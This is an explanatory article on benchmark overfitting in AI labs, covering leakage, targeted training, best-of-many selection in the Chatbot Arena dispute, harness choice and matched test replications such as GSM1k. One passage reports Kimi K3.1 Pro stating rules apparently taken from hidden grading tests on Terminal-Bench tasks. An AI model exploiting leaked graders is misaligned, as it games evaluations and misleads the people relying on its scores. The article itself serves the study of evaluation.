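# Benchmark overfitting and narrow focus in AI labs: how to tell whether results generalise

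## What does it mean for a benchmark result to generalise?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments take the scores as evidence of what the model can do on other work. A result generalises if the model does about as well on that other work as its score would lead people to expect. The opposite is benchmark overfitting, where a model, or a company's whole way of building models, comes to fit particular tests better than it fits the abilities those tests are meant to measure.

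*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the translation and vision research it had funded on grand promises was making progress. DARPA published data for building systems and then scored the systems on data their builders had not seen, which is still the core of the method.

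SWE-bench Verified is a programming test built from 500 real bug fixes in twelve public Python projects. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a project's code and a description of the bug, then edits the code. The graders run unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) to see whether the edit worked. They withhold the human programmer's fix and the tests that came with it, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. The score is the share of bugs fixed. However, the human fixes have been on the open web all along because the projects are public.

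Every test of a model uses a harness, the software that supplies prompts and tools, stores a record of earlier steps and limits how much effort the model may spend. As Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a score for an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps) reflects both the model and the harness. The harness can make a very large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's model at maximum effort scored 62.7% in the plain harness that ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, uses for every company's models. It scored 98.6% in a harness that kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. The effect is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, at up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch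 AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. A ten-point gap between two models tested in different harnesses may therefore come entirely from the harnesses.

### From a score to an ability

Almost everyone cares about a broader skill than fixing those 500 bugs, such as fixing bugs in general, programming, or perhaps reasoning. Social scientists call such a skill a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct, a definition that Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply to language models in *Measuring what Matters*.

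Part of the inference is ordinary statistics, because the tasks in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across all the questions like them. Generalized accuracy is less certain because it depends on which questions happened to get into the test, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. If a model's generalized accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the chance selection of questions typically moves the score by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 80% and 500 questions, that is 1.8 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent of the model and of each other, and that they all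 come from one population. Freiesleben and Zezulka list these conditions, along with a large enough sample, as sufficient for generalising from the sample to the population.

The rest of the inference is harder, and more questions of the same sort do not help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit several rival generalisations. A model that does well on a test of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions about a text it has in front of it, or only at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Every answer on the test fits all three explanations, so only different work, such as a research memo that needs current case law, can distinguish them.

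Comparing tests helps show what they measure. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that a test that is valid for humans may not be valid for AI systems. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with awkward numbers.

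Benchmark makers often don't argue for any of this. For their systematic review, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts go through 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, because agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect) on the papers that two experts read, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, reviewer disagreement is unlikely to explain why nearly half the papers lacked evidence of validity. The review's worked example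 was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reviewers judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people use it as a measure of "logical reasoning".

### How far a result may carry

"Generalise" has no fixed distance attached to it. With SWE-bench Verified as the starting point, the steps outwards look roughly like this:

| Step | Example |
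| --- | --- |
| The same items | The same 500 bugs, on another run |
| New items of the same kind | Other bugs from the same projects, collected in the same way |
| Altered tasks | One of the 500 bugs with a requirement changed |
| Other tasks in the domain | Designing a new feature, or working in another programming language |
| Other domains | Legal research, or an unfamiliar game |
| Ordinary use | A company's programmers using the model on their own code for a month |

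A result can fail at any of these steps, and it can hold in one respect while failing in another. The classic example is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by following the original procedure, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that the ranking of the models stayed the same. The original results were therefore a good guide for choosing the best model, but they badly understated the error rate on new pictures. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar drop on altered tasks. On 89 programming tasks, small changes to the requirements or the starting code lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may only mean that the changed tasks are harder.

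Reynolds argues that studies of each step from test to workplace often don't form a chain, even when every study is sound. For example, a benchmark may show that a base model answers questions about supplied legal texts, and a law firm may show that its lawyers produce good memos with an AI tool. The firm's trial covers a different object (model, search system and lawyer together) and different work, so it replaces the benchmark result rather than extending it. He also cites a case where the last step went wrong. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

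### Four causes of a misleading score

Test-set leakage is the entry of a benchmark's own questions or answers into training data. The score then reflects recall. Leakage needs no bad intent, since labs train on enormous amounts of text from the web. The most direct evidence is a model that reproduces test material nobody showed it, so the way to look for leakage is to search the model's output for such material. (Finding none doesn't prove that the training data were clean.)

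Benchmark-targeted training means training on data made to resemble a benchmark without containing its items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study a broad form of it, which covers any use of knowledge about the test tasks in training. They say it is not malpractice, but it does distort comparisons between models. A search for leaked questions will miss it, and new items of the same kind may miss it too, because practice on similar questions should also help with new ones. Better checks are to alter the tasks or to give every model the same practice before the test. At equal training compute, newer models led older ones by about 7 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, but those leads almost disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all 56 base models in their study the same practice. Those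 models are old now, but the method does not depend on their age.

Adaptive overfitting comes from repeatedly using the same test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a lab has twenty versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and runs each on the same 500 questions. If their errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 83% on average, by luck alone. In practice the gain is smaller, because similar versions miss the same questions. This can happen without any leaked questions or improper training. The gain disappears on a new sample of questions, so the right check is a held-out test, whose items the developer has neither trained on nor used to choose between models. ARC Prize, for example, reports leading scores only on task sets that it keeps private or semi-private, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But even a hidden test is no longer held out for a lab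 that uses its scores to choose between versions.

With honest specialisation, the score is accurate and the skill is real but narrow. The model does well on new items and probably on altered ones too, but readers are wrong to expect the skill to extend further. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models that do well on one published benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a sharply narrow profile stands out. Detecting it takes a held-out domain, meaning a whole kind of task, such as a new game, that played no part in the model's training or selection. Clean examples are hard to find. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. That rules out memorised play of this game, but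 the model could have learned from the first Slay the Spire, which had been public for years.

### A worked example

Suppose two models have these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Public test | New items of the same kind | Neighbouring task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| Model B | 85% | 84% | 75% |

If both sets have 500 questions, A's fall from 90 to 82 is probably real, because the 95% margin of error on the fall is about 4 points. With 100 questions each, the margin would be nearly 10 points, and the fall could be due to chance. The new questions could also be harder, so it helps to compare A with B, which lost only one point. A lost 7 points more than B. With 500 questions per set, the margin on that difference is about 6 points (treating the two models' errors as independent), so the difference is only slightly larger than chance would plausibly explain.

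So A seems to have had some advantage specific to the public questions. Either leakage or adaptive overfitting could explain it. Picking the best of twenty versions is unlikely to add 8 points by luck alone, which makes leakage somewhat more likely, although a lab can inflate its score further by tuning step by step against one test. Targeted training is a less likely explanation because it should have raised A's score on the new questions too, unless they differ in format from the old ones. The scores alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations, so the obvious next step is to search A's output for test material.

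On the neighbouring task, A's drop of 22 points means little by itself. Percentages from different tests do not share a scale, and 60% on a hard task may reflect more skill than 82% on an easy one. (Item response theory, a statistical method, can address this by estimating ability and difficulty on one scale.) The comparison with B is more informative. The two models are level on new items, within the margin of error, but 15 points apart on the neighbouring task. Either targeted training or legitimate specialisation could have made A narrower. Alternatively, B may be unusually strong at the neighbouring task, or the harness there may suit it. Two models and one neighbouring task can't rule out these explanations, so it would be worth testing a few more of each.

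A's 5-point headline lead has disappeared, so a buyer whose work closely resembles the benchmark has little reason to prefer either model. A buyer with the neighbouring kind of work has some reason to prefer B. Both conclusions hold whether or not A's developer did anything wrong.

### One model or a whole lab

These numbers also don't support a claim about the lab that built A. Even if A's score overstates its ability, that is a finding about one release. Concluding that the lab's research programme is aimed at benchmarks would require a pattern over several releases.

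Successive models from the same company can differ greatly, as two from the Chinese company Moonshot show. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted the tasks on which a model, while working, stated rules that were missing from its instructions but appeared to come from the hidden grading tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on 1. An automatic judge identified these cases from one attempt per task, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, judging Moonshot by only one of these models would have given a wrong impression of the other.

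A convincing case against a lab would show the same kind of gap in release after release and on more than one benchmark family (benchmarks with similar task types, formats and grading). The gap would also have to be larger than in rival labs' models from the same period, tested under the same harness. Even then, the releases are not independent evidence. Reynolds warns that shared data or model lineage can make separate pieces of evidence depend on each other. If one leaked dataset got into a base model, every later model built on that base could inherit the contamination, and the repeated gaps would look like lab policy even though they came from a single accident.

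## How does a lab fit its models to a benchmark without copying the answers?

A lab can gain several points on a benchmark, and sometimes tens of points, without training on any test questions. It can test many versions of a model and publish the highest score, which is partly luck. It can train the model on the test's format or on material that resembles the test. It can also pick the harness that suits its model and report only the favourable results. Few of these practices break a rule, and labs need some of them to build good models.

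### Picking the best of many versions

When a lab tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. How much luck adds depends on how many versions the lab tests and how much random error the particular questions or judges introduce into each score.

If $k$ versions are equally good and their noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the true ability by $\sigma m_k$ on average. Here $m_k$ is the expected largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With noise of 10 rating points, this gives:

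| Versions tested | $m_k$ | Points added by luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 |

So a lab with 27 equally good versions gains about 20 points by publishing the best score, and the winner would on average lose all 20 if retested. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions. Noise matters more, since four times as much test data halves $\sigma$ and therefore the gain.

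In practice, versions differ in quality. Suppose their true abilities also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score out of 27 is then about 28 points above the average version's ability, and half of that difference comes from real ability. The lab has picked a better model but published a score about 14 points too high.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

These numbers are close to a real case. Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the votes into ratings, where a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of head-to-head votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of their models on the site without publishing the scores.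 Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, also tested the live site by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points for each score if they are the usual 95% margins.

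LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that those margins overlap, so the two scores are no evidence of different performance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that chance alone can move a model up several places and that a company with many entries can pick the lucky one.

The operators also denied that the testing was unfair. They wrote that their testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit private versions if capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine for Cohere. They estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much larger simulated gains, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the Arena, objects that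 the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread and mixed real differences between versions with luck.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of that gain probably comes from real differences between the simulated versions. The Arena's 11 points come from luck alone and imply noise of about 5 points per score. With 27 versions, noise of 5 points would add about 10 points, and noise of 10 points (as in the Cohere experiment) would add about 20. Luck therefore plausibly added 10 to 20 points to a score like Meta's at the time of selection.

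Fresh votes then dilute the luck in the score. If a version had 1,000 votes and its score was 20 points too high by luck when the company chose it, another 2,000 votes would cut the excess to about 7 points, assuming that the rating weights all votes equally. When a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. This is a reasonable fix for luck. The blogger Simon Willison was still disappointed by the Arena's first response, because companies could test dozens of models without publishing the weaker scores, which deprives the public of useful information about how well those companies are doing.

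More votes also can't correct the score of a model that suits Arena voters better than it suits other people, because they would only confirm that Arena voters like it. In April 2025 the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They also added the publicly downloadable version of the model to the site.

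### Training data shaped like the test

Private testing also produces training data. Companies that serve their own models to the Arena see the prompts users send to those models, and entering more models gets them more prompts. Training on one month's prompts can help a model win votes the next month, because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

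To measure the value of such data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model with the same budget, varying only the share of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, using another AI model as the judge. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on the knowledge test MMLU changed little (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

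LMArena objected that the result is not evidence about the live Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two, but a correlation across existing models could weaken once someone trains a model for one of the tests. The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of narrowness than they may seem, because training on conversations could make a model much better at conversation in general without teaching it new facts.

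Labs can also generate training data for a specific benchmark, and they sometimes say so. *SemanticAgent* (2026) describes a system that generates practice questions for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-English question into a database query. Its developers built a separate training set for each benchmark, including 40,000 pairs of questions and queries for Spider 1.0 and 30,000 for BIRD. They worked from the structure and sample contents of the databases, used none of the benchmarks' own question-and-query pairs, and discarded synthetic examples that shared too many word sequences with the test. They also reserved three variants of Spider for evaluation only. By the usual standards, this avoids copying the answers, and a company might sensibly do the same to prepare a model for its own database. But the resulting score is for a model trained specifically for the benchmark's databases,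 so a buyer who skips such training for their own database should expect worse results.

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, tested how far this kind of practice inflates scores. They trained models of several sizes under controlled conditions, some on synthetic data resembling a benchmark and some directly on the test set. To separate inflation from real learning, they used a held-out set matched to the benchmark in the capability it requires. Their Inflation Score is the growth in the gap between the two sets:

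$$I = (B_{\text{aug}} - H_{\text{aug}}) - (B_0 - H_0)$$

where $B$ is accuracy on the benchmark, $H$ is accuracy on the held-out set, "aug" marks the model with the extra data and 0 marks the same model without it. To take invented numbers, suppose a model scores 60% on both sets without the extra data, and 80% and 65% with it. The Inflation Score is 15 points. The other 5 points of the benchmark gain also appeared on the held-out set, so they look like real learning.

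Thankaraj and colleagues found that synthetic data near the benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test itself. So fresh questions that need the same skill can sometimes expose targeted training after all. They also wrote Factory-GSM, a version of the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution and changes the story around it. Models with the benchmark-like training did substantially worse on it, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to the surface of GSM8K problems. (A rewrite can be harder to read than the original, so the useful comparison is with the drop for models that had no such training.)

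The usual filters are poorly suited to catching this kind of fitting. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough filter, in which the developers checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. But every task can pass such a check while the training set as a whole is still concentrated around a benchmark.

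Thankaraj and colleagues detected the specialised training better, though imperfectly, by comparing gradients than by comparing meanings. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's internal numbers, so they could check whether an example changes the model in the same way that practice on the benchmark would. They found similar patterns when they audited 46 publicly downloadable models, so the problem probably exists outside the experiment too. The evidence about any single model in such an audit is weaker, because outsiders normally have no copy trained without the suspect data for comparison.

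### Practice on the task format

A model can also score higher if its training prepares it for the kind of questions in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task", which includes some ordinary decisions. A lab may put question-and-answer templates into its pretraining data, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one with the best benchmark results. Choosing a mixture this way lets the benchmark influence what the model learns, even though it doesn't add any test questions to the training data.

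Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of a test's format from the effect of memorised questions. Two older tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are normally scored by taking the answer that the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Scored this way, models from before and after November 2023 did about equally well at the same training compute. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to the continuation method cut the newer models' lead on that test from about 7 points to less than one. Memorised questions are an unlikely explanation, because the questions were the same in both formats, and the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice.

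Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their remedy, equal practice for every model, by first giving extra practice to only some of the older models. This produced a gap of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. They then trained both groups on the same task data, and the gaps shrank to under a point. The remedy can therefore undo this kind of advantage, at least when researchers have created it on purpose.

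Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training set, chose the best checkpoint with separate validation questions, and then ran the test. Agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two lists rank the same things. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a random pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

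Zhang and colleagues say this ranking reflects a model's potential, so it suits a buyer who plans to fine-tune. The ordinary score is more useful to a buyer who will use the model unchanged. The models tested were also small (14 billion parameters or fewer), and the method requires training the models being compared, which companies often don't allow for their strongest ones.

The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset it practised on. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first learns the format by practising on that question with reinforcement learning. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers,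 and is rewarded for giving the answer that it reaches most often across repeated attempts.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average, but after equal practice the average lead almost disappeared.

Practice on the benchmark might itself teach the base model to reason. Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 in half, trained on one half and found nearly the same accuracy on the other, so the model was not merely fitting particular questions. But it could have learned either a format or mathematics, and this test can't show which. I think the small amount of practice is stronger evidence that the base model already had most of the skill, because a 27-point gap would otherwise be hard to close with one labelled question and a few hundred without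 answers.

### Choosing the harness and the results

After training, a lab chooses how to run the tests and which results to show. Both choices can repeat the best-of-many problem. If a lab tries ten harnesses and reports the best result, its score benefits from luck as well as better engineering.

Four companies released models in one week of September 2026 and reported scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Fable 5.1. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) argues that these scores did not come from a single experiment. Meta ran its own model and took its competitors' scores from a public leaderboard. Google relied mostly on other companies' figures for their own models. A company may therefore test its new model with the newest harness and the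 highest effort setting, then compare it with older results that rival models got on weaker setups.

Labs also reported different scores for the same model. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic and Google listed 75.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5, while Meta listed 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Meta's scores were higher. It reported 50.3% for Opus 5 and 46.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic reported 26.9% and 19.6%. Different versions of the benchmark, tools, budgets or scoring rules are more likely explanations than Meta understating its rivals' results.

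Marie cites an earlier case in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model. That is more than the 8-point spread between the four DeepSWE scores, so Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is no real evidence that it is better at programming, and no evidence that Meta cheated.

Selective reporting is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely see the results that a lab leaves out. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that 11 developers together highlighted 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

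This lets developers choose benchmarks that flatter their models. If two equally good models take 20 tests, chance will put each ahead on about ten, and each developer can publish a table in which its own model wins. But the variety also has innocent explanations. Some models have special purposes, and labs had little time to adopt benchmarks released late in 2025. The study also covered announcements and blog posts but left out the longer technical documents, where labs may report more.

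### Automated search

The best-of-many calculation assumes that the versions are independent. An automated search is more powerful because it uses each score to choose the next version. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same held-out data as a form of contamination that reaches the model through the evaluator, even though no test data enters the training set.

A lab can raise its score on a test using only the scores of earlier attempts. If it submits 100 randomly filled answer sheets to a test with 500 yes-or-no questions, the best sheet will score about 56%. The lab can then flip every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and answer each question by a majority vote of all 100 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 64% on average, although nobody has read a single question. On new questions it would score 50%.

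Real searches start from sensible candidates, but they can go wrong in the same way. For example, a search for faster GPU code (programs for the chips that run AI models) might time each candidate on a few input sizes and pick code that is fast only at those sizes. The remedy is to time the winner once, on sizes the search didn't use.

### Why labs aim at benchmarks, and the case for doing so

Developers need frequent feedback, and benchmarks provide it easily. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that companies may run them regularly throughout a model's development. Skills with quick automatic tests will tend to get more attention than skills that take an expert a week to judge. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that raising scores is expensive, but labs have a much clearer playbook for it than for creating meaningful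 benchmarks.

It is also cheaper for a lab to stay within a few benchmark families. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models a developer who chooses which of a leaderboard's datasets to train on. The paper assumes that each dataset has a fixed cost, however far the developer raises the model's ranking on it, so a developer who has paid for a dataset has no reason to stop partway. Something similar probably holds for a whole benchmark family. Once a lab has built practice environments and graders for fixing bugs, preparing for another bug-fixing benchmark costs little extra, while an unfamiliar domain requires new environments and graders. These savings could narrow a lab's research even if nobody intended it.

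One defence of fitting models to a benchmark is that aiming at a good test can be a good way to build a skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The comparison works best where practice builds general skills, since learning to pick letters in a multiple-choice test is less useful outside the test.

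Moritz Hardt, who worked on both of his institute's equal-practice studies, gives the historical version of this defence in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). Under statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them online and competed on them for years. Replications of the classic image tests still found little adaptive overfitting, and models that ranked higher on ImageNet generally ranked higher elsewhere. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase also quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

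He doesn't think this record applies to language models. The ImageNet competitors all trained on the same data, whereas language-model developers choose their own, so a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better". Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile because adding weak models can change the order at the top.

Wang and Heckel's experiment gives some support to the defence. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from a stronger model's output, kept a consistent lead over the base models even after equal practice, so they had evidently learned more than the format. But all four benchmarks were mathematical, so the lead could reflect a real but narrow skill.

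## Do the scores hold on new versions of the same test?

If part of a model's score depends on the particular questions in a benchmark, the model should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Researchers can check this with a fresh version of the benchmark, a set of new or altered questions that should require the same skills and be equally hard. They run the same models on both versions and measure how far each model's score falls.

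Researchers can't easily make a new version of a test exactly as hard as the original. If the new questions are slightly harder, even a model whose original score was not inflated will lose points. Researchers therefore match the new questions to the old ones as closely as they can, then compare how much each model's score drops.

### Building a matched copy

One well-documented new version of GSM8K is GSM1k, which a team at the data company Scale AI built and described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps. The team estimated the number of steps from the calculations marked in GSM8K's published solutions.

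Other people then solved every problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team threw out any problem where the answers disagreed. This step and a general quality check cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. Finally, the team cut it to 1,205 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because language models make more mistakes with big numbers.

The team checked the match in three ways:

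- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, and tried to pick out the new one, succeeded 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference is within chance.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

The odd-one-out check is good evidence that the problems look alike, but they could still differ in difficulty. The timed check is weak. The 14 people varied so much that its results would fit new problems that took 10% longer to solve, or ones that people solved 25% faster. The old models were also among the weakest in the study, and a model that gets most problems wrong on both tests provides little evidence about a small difference in difficulty.

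The team kept GSM1k private, but it had to send the problems to AI companies' servers to test their models. It therefore held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked.

### Comparing drops

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) splits a drop in score between two tests into three parts: fitting the model to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the tests, and chance in the selection of questions. Using more questions reduces the role of chance, but with only one model, nobody can tell how much of the remaining drop comes from fitting and how much from difficulty.

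A second model helps, because it faces the same difference in difficulty. If models A and B take both tests, the useful quantity is

$$D = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

Statisticians call $D$ a difference of differences. It is the part of A's drop that harder questions alone don't explain. In the first section's worked example, A fell by 8 points and B by 1, so $D$ is 7 points. The formula has the same form as the Inflation Score, but it uses another company's model instead of the clean copy, which outsiders normally lack.

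The method assumes that harder questions cost both models the same number of points, which is often false. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, Recht and colleagues found that scores on their fresh version closely followed a straight line:

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

with both scores in percent. A model with 98% on the old pictures should therefore score about 93% on the new ones, and a model with 90% should score about 79%. The weaker model loses 5 or 6 points more, even though both are exactly on the line. A fair comparison needs models with similar old scores, or enough models to fit such a line and see which ones fall well below it.

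$D$ also depends on the choice of B. If B has fitted the old test as much as A has, $D$ will be near zero and neither model will appear overfitted. The best comparison is a model of similar strength that finished training before the benchmark appeared, but there may not be one for a new benchmark.

### How many questions it takes

Small tests can't detect moderate overfitting. Suppose a model scores around 80% and researchers want to detect a real gap of $\delta$ between the two tests. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap if it exists), each test needs about

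$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. For a gap of 5 points at 80% accuracy, this gives $7.84 \times 0.32 / 0.0025$, or about 1,000 questions per test. Comparing two models' drops takes twice as many if their errors are independent:

| Gap to detect | Questions per test, one model's drop | Questions per test, two models' drops compared |
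| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 250 | 500 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 12,500 |

Two models tested on the same questions tend to miss the same ones, which makes the comparison between them more precise. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the numbers in the last column halve.

GSM1k is large enough to detect a 5-point drop but not a 2-point one. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs, and the smallest gap detectable by comparing it with a new version of the same size would be about 7 points. For the many newer coding benchmarks with only about a hundred tasks, it is around 15 points. Running each task several times helps only a little, because most of the uncertainty usually comes from which tasks are in the test.

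### The image and Kaggle replications

Most later work follows the example of the 2019 ImageNet study. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new pictures from the same photo site as the originals, uploaded in about the same years, and had online workers check them under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10. Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

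By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against these two test sets for almost a decade. The newest models, which were the product of the most tuning, lost slightly less accuracy on the new versions than older models did. If tuning had caused the drops, they should have lost the most. On ImageNet, one of the best models fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, an early neural network, fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%. A method that predates the neural networks lost 11.0 points. Equal overfitting in every model would also have kept the models' ranking the same, but it's hard to see why such different generations of models would have overfitted equally.

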